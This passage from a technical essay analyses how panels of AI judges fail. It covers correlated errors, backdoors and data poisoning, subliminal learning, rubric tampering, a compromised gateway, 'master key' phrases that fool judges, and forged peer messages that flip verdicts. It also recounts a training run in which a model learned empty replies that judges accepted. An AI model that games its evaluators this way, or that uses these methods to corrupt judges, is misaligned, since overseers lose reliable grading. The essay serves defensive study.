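| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.5 |

At a correlation of 0.4, going from seven judges to 21 triples the cost and adds about a quarter of a vote.

### Programs that failed together

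Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a vote decides between the outputs. The method's expected reliability depended on the programs failing independently, an assumption that Knight and Leveson (1986) tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

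Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before they ran it on a million more. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

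About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and every shared fault that Knight and Leveson had analyzed appeared in programs from both universities. In one case, more than one student remembered that three points lie on a line if the angle at one of them is 0 degrees but forgot that the same is true at 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may be less reliable than the theory for independent failures predicts, but not that it is useless.

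In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting in groups of three still cut the mean number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131.

Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for 56% of all the failures. Without it, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. Voting did little to correct the most common shared mistake, computing the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. The worst 5% of single programs failed on at least 429 inputs, and the worst 5% of groups failed on at least 419.

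### Nine judges from seven companies

Kohli made the most detailed measurement for AI judges. A panel of nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, each judged 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks which of two hypotheses fits a situation better. Each item in these three datasets had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. In RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two answers, which is the closest of these tasks to producing training labels.

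| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel | Best single judge | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the mean correlation between judges' errors was 0.391, which gives $9/(1+8\times0.391)$, or 2.18 votes. The expected accuracy of 94% comes from a simulation in which each judge kept its own error pattern but voted independently. A simpler calculation gives a similar answer. Nine independent judges at the panel's average accuracy of 67.5% would be right about 87% of the time if all their wrong votes went to the same wrong label, and 94.5% if the wrong votes split evenly between the two wrong labels. The real panel's accuracy was 15 points below the lower figure.

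All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. On 29 of the 51, they all chose the same wrong label. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

Some of these errors are debatable. Of the 51 items, 36 came from the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most, and on 22 of them, no label had the support of half the annotators. Ambiguity is not the main cause, though, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

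Kohli also tried to remedy this by rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the judges' replies, but each change left the number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and reduced accuracy to 69.2%.

Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The mean correlation was about 0.44 within a company and 0.39 between companies. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from two companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation at 0.60. A panel with only the best judge from each company had 1.93 effective votes.

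### How general the result is

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern across more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they shared neither company nor architecture, so replacing weak judges with strong ones can make the judges' errors more correlated.

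*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors were correlated even with those of a different kind of judge. The paper lists several possible causes, including overly literal reading, shared training influences and a reluctance to give top scores, but its data can't distinguish between them.

A panel with a low effective number of votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used seven models with three prompts each to check whether product descriptions supported statements such as "color: silver". The 21 judges had an error correlation of 0.36 and therefore about 2.6 effective votes. Yet the panel matched the reference labels on 95.0% of 12,726 products, and no single judge did better.

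That figure is somewhat inflated, because Scarinci and colleagues accepted a label without human review whenever the panel agreed with the program that had generated it. An expert checked 400 of those labels and found that 3% were wrong. The comparison between varying the model and varying the prompt is more useful. One prompt on three models reached 91.8%, while three prompts on one model reached 89.9%, so varying the model helped more.

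Acharya and colleagues report average correlations of 0.49 on two benchmarks and 0.71 on the third. These are correlations between the judges' scores, not their errors, so the formula would wrongly count perfect judges, whose scores have a correlation of 1, as a single vote. A better measure from the same paper is the correlation between whether one judge is close to the correct score and whether another is. It was between 0.45 and 0.53, so three judges had about 1.5 effective votes.

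### Whether better weighting can recover the loss

Weighting the judges' votes helped little in Kohli's tests and sometimes reduced accuracy. On MNLI, weighting the judges by their accuracy against the human labels raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%, while Dawid-Skene lowered it to 70.7%. The best stable result was on AlphaNLI, where Dawid-Skene closed 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that expected from independent judges. A method that also used the correlations between judges closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but reduced accuracy on AlphaNLI.

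CARE, which tries to separate shared biases from quality, has much better reported results. Zhao and colleagues tested it with 11 to 20 small open models as judges. It reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with a majority vote. That largest reduction was on UltraFeedback, where the average error fell from 0.851 to 0.623. The plain mean had an error of 0.686 on that dataset, so CARE improved on it by only 9%. Across all six scoring datasets, CARE's improvement over the mean averaged 17%.

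On datasets where the judges had to classify answers or pick the better one, one of CARE's two versions had the best accuracy in five out of six cases, but it wasn't always the same version. On SHP, a preference dataset, one version scored 69.5% and the other 54.3%, which was worse than the 62.6% from a majority vote. A developer without correct labels would find it hard to know which version to use.

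The two papers conflict less than they appear to, partly because their percentages measure improvement differently. Kohli reports the share of the gap that a method closes, while Zhao and colleagues report the reduction in error. Measured as a reduction in error, Kohli's 11% on AlphaNLI becomes 7%, and the 20.6% on RewardBench becomes 19%.

The judges and tasks also differ. Kohli's nine large models had similar error rates on MNLI (28% to 36%), so weighting them by accuracy could help only a little. Zhao and colleagues used models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, often on longer texts where length and style can influence a score. On a set of peer reviews, one of the biases CARE identified had a correlation of 0.49 with review length.

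CARE can reduce such a bias only if it is stronger in some judges than in others. If every judge gives long answers an extra point, the scores are the same as if long answers were really a point better. Citing an earlier version called *From Many Voices to One*, Kohli argues that CARE faces the same limit as the other methods, but did not test CARE. The limit is certain only for items like the 51 that all nine judges got wrong, because no rule that picks one of the judges' labels can be right on those items.

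### What correlation does to tolerance

The effective number of votes describes how much information honest judges provide, so it should not replace the actual number of judges in the $2f+1$ bound, which counts the votes an attacker controls. If the honest judges are all correct about an item, an attacker needs five of nine votes to change the label, even if the nine judges have only 2.18 effective votes. Putting 2.18 into the bound would wrongly suggest that nine judges cannot tolerate even one compromised judge.

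Acharya and colleagues recommend about three judges for the models they studied, because further judges add little information. That advice makes sense for ordinary errors, but extra judges are still useful under attack, because each honest vote counts against the attacker's votes even if it adds little information.

Correlation changes how often the honest judges cast more correct votes than a majority requires. A panel of seven with two compromised judges can tolerate only one mistake by an honest judge. If the honest judges' mistakes fall on the same items, more items have no such mistakes, and the attacker can't change those labels. Other items have so many that the label is wrong whatever the attacker does.

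In Kohli's MNLI results, all nine judges were right on 29% of the items. On those items, the correct label would still win the vote if an attacker took over any four judges. Nine independent judges with the same average accuracy would all be right on only about 3% of the items.

A simple model puts numbers on this. Suppose that each honest judge is right 80% of the time. On a random 40% of items, the honest judges vote as a block, which is also right 80% of the time, and on the remaining 60% they vote independently. Any two judges then have an error correlation of exactly 0.4, close to Kohli's 0.391. With two of seven judges compromised and always voting wrong, the five honest judges win whenever their block is right, so the panel's accuracy is

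$$0.4 \times 80\% + 0.6 \times 73.7\% = 76.2\%$$

The same correlation can also arise from hard items. Suppose that every honest judge is right on 61.5% of items, and that on the rest each is right only 48% of the time, independently of the others. Each judge is again right on 80% of all items, with an error correlation of 0.4. The table gives the accuracy of seven judges in each case:

| Compromised judges | Independent errors | Block voting on 40% of items | Hard items |
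|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.7% | 90.0% | 79.1% |
| 1 | 90.1% | 86.1% | 73.3% |
| 2 | 73.7% | 76.2% | 67.8% |
| 3 | 41.0% | 56.6% | 63.6% |

With no attacker, block voting lowers the panel's accuracy by almost seven points, which leaves seven judges about as good as three independent ones. It raises accuracy by 2.5 points when two judges are compromised and by almost 16 when three are, because the compromised judges are a minority and can't outvote an honest block. With three compromised judges, the share of items whose label they can decide falls from 58.9% to 35.3%.

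The developer can't make up for block voting by adding judges. Under independence, three extra honest judges for each compromised one were enough to restore the original accuracy of 96.7%. Under block voting, the block is wrong on 8% of all items, so accuracy can't exceed 92% however large the panel is.

The last column shows that the correlation alone doesn't determine how well a panel performs. When the errors come from hard items, seven honest judges are slightly worse than one, because a majority vote gets those items wrong even more often than a single judge does. Kohli's panel seems closer to this case. Under block voting, a panel with the same average accuracy and correlation would be at least 79% accurate on MNLI, well above the actual 72.0%.

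A developer can avoid choosing between such models by counting how many judges are right on each of several hundred labeled items. If $f$ judges are later compromised, a label is certain to stay correct only if at least

$$\frac{n+1}{2} + f$$

judges were right about it beforehand. For seven judges and $f=2$, that means six. The share of items that pass this test is a cautious estimate of the panel's accuracy under attack, and it requires no assumption about correlation. It does assume that the judges were honest during the count and that the attacker's items resemble the labeled ones.

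### RoPoLL's guarantee for correlated panels

Acharya and colleagues also give a version of their geometric median theorem for correlated judges. The limit on the error stays the same, but the probability of exceeding it is now at most

$$\frac{1}{\beta^2\, n_{\text{eff}}}$$

The slack $\beta$ must be smaller than one half minus the corrupted share of reports. Even with no corruption, $\beta^2$ is therefore less than one quarter, and the bound exceeds 1 unless the panel has more than four effective votes. A bound above 1 is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. Three judges have too few effective votes even if they are fully independent. With their actual 1.5 effective votes and the recommended slack of 0.1, the formula gives a bound of 67.

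Adding judges would not solve this, because getting more than four effective votes requires a correlation below 0.25, and Acharya and colleagues measured at least 0.45. If 30% of reports are corrupted, the requirement rises to more than 25 effective votes, which is possible only with a correlation below 0.04.

Acharya and colleagues concede that the guarantee is uninformative for three judges. It also doesn't work for 10 to 30 judges with a correlation of 0.2 and a slack of 0.2, though they suggest it would, because such panels have between 3.6 and 4.4 effective votes and the formula gives values between 5.7 and 7. Only the deterministic result behind the theorem, which doesn't assume independence, still holds for these panels.

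### Attacks that need no compromised judge

Block voting raises accuracy under attack only on average over all items. An attacker who can choose or write the items can look for those on which the honest judges share a mistake. In the block-voting model, all the honest judges are wrong on at least 8% of items. If the attacker sends only those items, every label is wrong even if no judge is compromised.

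Shared mistakes can be easy to trigger. Zhao and colleagues gave their judges the correct answer to each question along with a response that contained only a punctuation mark or a phrase such as "Thought process:". Under a majority vote, the panel accepted between 44% and 67% of these responses, depending on which of six texts was used. CARE reduced the rate to zero for two of the texts but left it between 37% and 50% for the other four.

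Repeated attempts make judges' errors a bigger problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of AI safety judges with 6,642 human labels for responses to harmful requests, and found that the judges often did little better than chance. One of the attacks it studied, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. Much of the attack's apparent success came from harmless responses that the judge had misclassified as harmful.

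The same selection works against a panel. Suppose an attacker submits ten different bad answers and needs the panel to accept one. If the panel wrongly accepts each with a probability of 3.3%, as seven independent judges would, and its verdicts on different answers are unrelated, the attacker succeeds 29% of the time. If block voting raises the error rate to 10.0%, the attacker succeeds 65% of the time. An attacker who knows which models are on the panel, and has access to them, can test answers privately and submit only one that fools most of them.

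## When one attack reaches several judges

A panel of seven can tolerate three compromised judges under the $2f+1$ bound, but the bound doesn't give the probability of a fourth. If each takeover requires a separate attack, four takeovers are unlikely. But judges often share a base model, a rubric or the software that runs them, and an attacker who controls a shared part controls every judge that depends on it.

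### The cost of a shared part

Suppose that an attacker compromises each of seven judges with a probability of 5%, independently. (The 5% is only an illustration, since nobody has a good estimate.) The attacker controls a majority with probability

$$\sum_{k=4}^{7} \binom{7}{k}\, 0.05^k\, 0.95^{\,7-k} \approx 0.00019$$

or about once in 5,000 panels. Now suppose that four of the judges are versions of one base model, which the attacker compromises with the same probability of 5%. The attacker then controls a majority at least once in 20 panels, about 260 times as often.

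| Judges that share a base model | Chance that the attacker controls a majority |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 5,200 |
| 2 | 1 in 860 |
| 3 | 1 in 108 |
| 4 | 1 in 20 |

If honest judges are right 80% of the time, even three compromised judges are enough to make a panel of seven mislabel 59% of the items they attack. If judges were compromised independently, three or more of the seven would be compromised only 0.4% of the time, but if three share a base model, the figure is at least 5%.

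### Pretraining data from the web

In pretraining, language models learn to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web. An attacker who publishes poisoned pages could therefore reach the models of several companies at once. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many pages this might take. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

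The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. The extra clean text didn't weaken the attack. If the attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share, a company can't protect its model by collecting more text.

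This result falls well short of showing that an attacker could compromise a panel. The scoring program can drop a judge's reply if it is gibberish, so a readable but wrong verdict does more harm. Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, but further training on clean text slowly weakened it, and a judge goes through a lot of further training before anyone uses it. Nobody seems to have shown that one set of web pages can flip the verdicts of judges from several companies.

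### Base weights

The evidence is stronger for base models that developers download and fine-tune. In *BadJudge*, the attacker poisoned the training of one judge. If the base weights were poisoned instead, every judge built on them would contain the backdoor unless fine-tuning removed it.

*MetaBackdoor* (2026) tests this with a trigger based on the length of the input. The researchers trained a model to reveal its hidden instructions when the trigger was present, then fine-tuned it to classify news articles. The attack still worked about 40% of the time. The model classified 91.55% of the articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base, so checking its accuracy would not have helped to detect the attack.

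Even a weakened backdoor can do damage if several judges have it. Suppose that four of seven judges share a poisoned base model, that each responds to the trigger on 40% of attacked items, and that judges are otherwise right 80% of the time with independent errors. The panel then mislabels 25% of attacked items if the four respond to the trigger independently of each other, and 42% if they all respond on the same items, compared with 3.3% of items when there is no attack.

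A developer can check how well its own fine-tuning removes backdoors by planting a known backdoor, fine-tuning on clean data for the same task, then fine-tuning on unrelated tasks such as coding and math, and measuring how much of the backdoor remains. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes this procedure.

### Training on another model's outputs

Developers often train small judges on labels or text from a larger model, the teacher. If the teacher mislabels items that contain a trigger and those items are in the training data, the new judge can learn the same mistake, whatever base model it uses. A less obvious risk is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait.

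Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025. They told a teacher model to love a certain animal, had it continue lists of numbers, and removed anything that wasn't a number. A student model fine-tuned on the numbers came to prefer the same animal. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Owls* that the preference transferred when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when they came from different ones, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.

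The same-base condition now looks like a strong tendency rather than a strict rule. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what small teacher and student models had in common, and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student's preference exceeded every control's | Median increase in those runs |
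|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

All four rates are well above chance, but the effect is far weaker when the models differ. Tang and colleagues also cite two papers in which a preference passed between model families through ordinary filtered text, which can carry more meaning than numbers.

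A backdoor would do more harm in a judge than a fondness for owls. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then used the teacher's number sequences to train a student with the same base model. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and on none with a man's name. In this experiment, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than the text alone.

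A judge's preference labels can also pass a trait to the model trained on them. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral student model wrote five number sequences for each prompt, and a judge with the same base model only chose which sequence to prefer and which to reject. When the judge was told to love cats, training on its choices raised the student's preference for cats by 5.5 points relative to a control, and training on the reversed choices lowered it by 7.9. The choices were read from the judge's internal probabilities, so the result is weaker evidence about a judge that states its verdict in words.

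The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it disappeared when they trained all of a student's weights instead of a small add-on (LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that uses less compute). It also mostly disappeared when they changed the student's standing instructions after training. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favorite animals under the instructions used in training, but in only 12.9% with no instructions. However, Tang and colleagues got transfer when they trained all the weights of a very small model.

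It seems reasonable to treat panel judges that share both a base model and a teacher as a single group. If they share only a teacher, the main danger is labels that are plainly wrong, which the developer can look for in the training data.

### Shared rubrics and prompts

A panel usually gives every judge the same rubric, so tampering with that one text affects all of them. Ding and colleagues' altered rubrics kept a judge's benchmark accuracy while lowering its accuracy elsewhere, which they call rubric-induced preference drift. They searched for the rubrics using Qwen3-14B, then gave them unchanged to two other models. These are the results for the harmlessness task with the largest drop:

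| Judge | Benchmark accuracy, original → altered rubric | Target accuracy, original → altered rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 68.6% → 70.6% | 82.6% → 54.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 59.7% → 68.2% | 82.2% → 60.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.8% → 68.9% | 73.1% → 54.3% |

Gemma is the cleanest test because DeepSeek-V3 also wrote the edits. Gemma's target accuracy fell by almost 22 points, while its benchmark accuracy rose by 8.5. On the two helpfulness tasks, it lost only about two and five points.

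Majority voting recovers little of these losses. Ding and colleagues also tried accepting a rubric only if it did well on a second benchmark. This cut the largest loss on a helpfulness task from 9.5 points to 4.3, but the loss on the harmlessness task in the table remained 27.9 points.

An attacker might be able to change the rubric without permission to edit it, by adding mislabeled examples to a developer's error reports. In the experiment, an AI model rewrote the rubric using examples of the judge's supposed errors. The researchers had marked some correct verdicts as errors, and the rewriting model had no information about these false marks.

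### Serving software

Many developers call their judges through a gateway, a program that uses one interface to send requests to models from different companies. LiteLLM, a popular gateway, connects to more than 100 models. On October 21, 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM.

According to the company's account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), in May staff accidentally published a master key for an internal tool. They removed the file containing it but did not revoke the key. In October the attacker used the key to take control of the company's code repositories and released version 1.107.0. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the package was available for about two hours and that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. This was the second such attack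 on LiteLLM that year.

The malicious version stole passwords and access keys, and there is no report that it changed any model's replies. But a gateway handles every prompt and reply, so an attacker who controls one could rewrite the verdicts of all the judges behind it. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study that found malicious services of this kind already in use. These services could alter a model's instructions to software tools or steal secrets. Using seven judges from seven companies would not protect against such an attack if they all used one gateway.

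Judges that a developer runs on its own machines can share flaws too, even when they use different programs. In November 2025, The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* reported flaws that let an attacker run code on servers using software from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, and the open-source projects vLLM and SGLang. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traces the flaws to code that programmers copied from one project to another, sometimes line for line.

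### Inputs that fool many judges

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes inputs that fool many judges at once, which the researchers discovered when a training run collapsed. The model in training had learned to give very short replies that contained no answer, and the judge accepted them. The researchers then tested ten such replies on 12 judges, using five sets of reasoning questions. The judges were given the correct answers, so they should have rejected every reply.

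| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one reply on one question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The general-purpose models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, the panel of small open models in the 2026 tests of CARE had the same weakness.

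A panel of judges from three companies can fail almost as badly as a single judge. On school math problems, one stock phrase fooled Qwen2.5-72B 90.8% of the time, Llama 3 70B 86.6% and GPT-4o 53.6%. However their errors are related, Qwen and Llama must both have accepted the phrase on at least 77.4% of the problems ($90.8 + 86.6 - 100$), so a majority vote of the three would accept it at least that often.

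A judge doesn't always inherit its teacher's weaknesses. Multi-sub RM is a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on labels from Qwen2.5-72B, but its false-positive rate is far below that of either model. Master-RM-7B was trained on the same data plus 20,000 opening sentences from model answers, all labeled as incorrect. This nearly eliminated false positives, including on replies that weren't in its training data.

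Other remedies were less reliable. Leaving the question out of the prompt, so that the judge compared only the reply with the correct answer, reduced Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 87.6% to zero on school math, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general questions. Taking the majority verdict from five step-by-step runs of one judge lowered the rate from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. A simpler precaution is to have a program reject replies that contain no answer before they reach any judge. If inputs that pass this check reliably fool a judge, the developer should count that judge as compromised on those items.

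### Counting groups instead of judges

The developer can account for shared parts when choosing $f$:

1. List what each judge depends on: its base model, any teacher, its rubric and prompt, the company that supplies it, and the software that runs it or carries its replies.
2. For each of these parts, count the judges that depend on it. They form a group.
3. Set $f$ to the size of the largest group. If an attacker might control two parts at once, use the largest number of judges that any two parts cover together.
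4. Check that the aggregation rule still works with that many compromised judges.

Groups can overlap, and the developer shouldn't merge them just because they have a member in common. If judges A and B share a base model, and B and C share a server, an attack on the base model can reach A and B, and an attack on the server can reach B and C, but neither can reach all three.

Take a hypothetical panel of seven, whose members all use the same rubric:

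| Judge | Base model | Teacher | How the developer runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Open model 1 | Model X | Own server |
| B | Open model 1 | Model X | Own server |
| C | Open model 1 | None (human labels) | Own server |
| D | Open model 2 | Model X | Own server |
| E | Closed, company P | Unknown | Gateway |
| F | Closed, company Q | Unknown | Gateway |
| G | Closed, company Q | Unknown | Gateway |

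The panel's models come from four sources, but four of its judges run on the developer's server. Those four are the largest group with something in common besides the rubric, and they are already a majority. The next table shows the panel after each of a series of changes, assuming, as usual, that honest judges are right 80% of the time and make independent errors.

| Change | Largest group | Correct labels on attacked items |
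|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 7 (server) | 0% |
| Move D to a separate server with different software | 3 of 7 (several groups) | 41.0% |
| Remove B and C | 3 of 5 (gateway) | 0% |
| Call E, F and G directly, without the gateway | 2 of 5 (company Q; teacher X) | 51.2% |
| Replace D and G with judges that share no part with the others | 1 of 5 | 81.9% |
| Add two more such judges | 1 of 7 | 90.1% |

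Removing B and C protects the panel against an attack on open model 1, but it also makes the three judges behind the gateway a majority, so the developer has to recount every group after each change. Once the other problems are fixed, five unrelated judges are much safer than seven judges of which three are related. The five label 81.9% of attacked items correctly, compared with 41.0% for the seven. Without an attack, the five are only slightly less accurate, at 94.2% compared with 96.7%.

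All seven judges still share one rubric, so an attack on it could compromise all of them, and no aggregation rule works when every judge is compromised. The program that counts the votes is also a single point of failure, and pretraining data from the web may be another. The developer has to protect these parts directly, for example by requiring a second person to approve every change to the rubric and to the examples used to revise it. Giving each judge a separately written rubric would remove that shared weakness, but the judges might then disagree more, which would give attackers more room to shift a median.

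### What outsiders can't learn about closed models

The entries marked "unknown" in the example are typical. Companies with closed models rarely disclose what text a model was trained on, whether it learned from another model's outputs, or whether two of their models share a base model. Even a customer who pays to fine-tune a model may learn little about the process. Nief and colleagues studied open models because OpenAI gives no details of how its fine-tuning service works.

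A customer who buys access through a reseller may not know which model is answering. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), a study of such resellers, cites several investigations of model substitution, one of which covered 171 access points. If a reseller replaces two expensive models on a panel of judges with the same cheap one, that model gets two votes.

Measuring how often judges make the same mistakes doesn't fill this gap. Judges from different companies can have highly correlated errors, as Kohli's did, and a shared backdoor wouldn't add to the correlation until someone used the trigger. It is safer to group all of one company's models together and state that the count assumes different companies' models share no hidden part.

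*Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) proposes that the company running a model sign the important parts of each reply, so that a customer can detect changes made on the way. If companies did this, the gateway could not alter a verdict unnoticed, and the developer could stop counting the judges behind it as one group for that attack. A signature would not, however, reveal what the model was built from.

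## Keeping judges from influencing one another

The guarantees for voting rules hold only if each compromised judge controls only its own report. If judges see each other's verdicts, debate, or receive the same summary, a compromised judge can change honest judges' votes before the program counts them.

Take a panel of seven with one compromised judge and six honest ones that are each right 80% of the time, independently. With separate votes, the panel labels 90.1% of attacked items correctly. Now suppose that the honest judges first read the compromised judge's argument, and that it persuades some of those that were right to switch:

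| Share of correct honest judges that switch | Correct labels on attacked items |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90.1% |
| 10% | 78.0% |
| 25% | 54.4% |
| 50% | 17.9% |

A compromised judge that persuades a quarter of its correct colleagues does more damage than two compromised judges that can only vote, which would leave the panel's accuracy at 73.7%. Whoever writes a shared summary has even more influence, because the summary reaches all seven judges.

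### A false message to the whole panel

*Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, August 2026) measured how much one message can change a panel's verdicts. The reviewers were six open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each judged 200 items from each of six safety datasets as safe or unsafe, first alone and then again after a message. In the main condition, the message listed six peers who all gave the wrong answer, in lines such as "My current choice is A." In the control condition, all six peers abstained. The panel flagged an item if at least four of the six reviewers called it unsafe.

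These are the false-alarm rates on benign items:

| Condition | Average reviewer | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| Six peers abstain | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| Six peers say "unsafe" | 87.5% | 100% |

Voting reduced false alarms in the first two conditions and increased them in the third. An average of 87.5% would result if five reviewers flagged everything and the sixth flagged a quarter of the items. The results for individual models fit this pattern, with Qwen2.5-32B the main model that did not flag everything. Its lower flagging rate made no difference to the outcome because four votes were enough to flag an item.

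Asking the judges again doubled the panel's false alarms even when their peers were silent. The control therefore isolates the effect of the false message, but a developer deciding whether to hold a second round should compare the 100% with 21.6%.

Judges changed correct verdicts more often when more of their peers were wrong. On benign items that it had first called safe, Qwen2.5-7B changed its verdict 6% of the time with no wrong peer, 29% with one and 91% with six. For Llama 3.1 8B, one wrong peer raised the rate from 44% to 78%.

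Reviewers followed a push toward "unsafe" far more often (75.3% of the time) than a push toward "safe" (16.8%). The panel's miss rate on harmful items rose only from 6.3% to 7.7%. An attacker could use such a message to block good answers much more easily than to get harmful ones accepted.

Because the peers were lines of text rather than real panel members, the experiment measures how easily a message sways a judge, not how a discussion would unfold. Larger or newer models may also resist better, though not uniformly. Among four OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its verdict on every benign item it had first called safe, GPT-4.1 mini on 8% to 20% of them, and the newer GPT-5.4 mini on 12% to 58%, depending on the dataset. A follow-up instruction to think independently restored only 44% of the verdicts that Qwen2.5-7B had changed.

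### Checking quotes against blind votes

An attacker who can edit the messages between judges doesn't need to compromise a judge. *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (Shu, 2026) tested this with seven models from seven companies. Each model looked at an image and chose the better of two answers about it. Before deciding, each judge received a statement about the image that was presented as another member's independent judgment. A model outside the panel had written the statement to be confident, plausible and false.

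These forged statements overturned 35.4% of correct verdicts on the larger of two datasets and 33.2% on the smaller. Genuine mistakes by panel members overturned 23.6% and 12.5%, but the forged statements were written to be concise and confident, so their style may explain the gap. Susceptibility ranged from 17.1% to 47.9% across the seven judges. In a separate test, Shu showed judges their own earlier statements and found that attributing them to a peer made no measurable difference, so removing names from quotes would probably not help much.

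The defense uses answers that the judges gave before they saw any quotes:

1. Each judge answers a factual question about the point on which the two candidate answers differ. It sees neither the candidates nor the other judges' opinions.
2. Before a quote reaches a judge, a program compares it with the majority of the other six judges' blind answers.
3. If the quote disagrees with that majority, the program discards it and keeps the verdict the judge gave without it.

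On the larger dataset, this blocked 84.9% of the forged statements and cut the net loss of accuracy from 20.3 points to 0.5. It also discarded 4.9% of correct statements from real members. That share is small, but the program discards a correct statement only when most of the panel disagrees with it, and those are the cases where a correct statement would help the panel most.

The check is a majority vote, so it has the same weaknesses. If the six other judges are honest, independent and each right 80% of the time, at least four of them support a false statement on 1.7% of items. If two of the six are compromised, that rises to 18.1%. A mistake that most honest judges share also gets through, and Shu warns that coordinated false quotes might as well. The check can't assess a claim about a detail that the blind question didn't cover. It works better against a false vote count like the one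 in Hu and Qu's message, because the program has the real votes.

### What discussion adds when every judge is honest

A judge that finds a bug in a program can point it out for the others to check. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) describes an early system, ChatEval, in which judges' verdicts after discussion correlated with human ratings about 10% to 16% better than a single judge's. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of having several judges.

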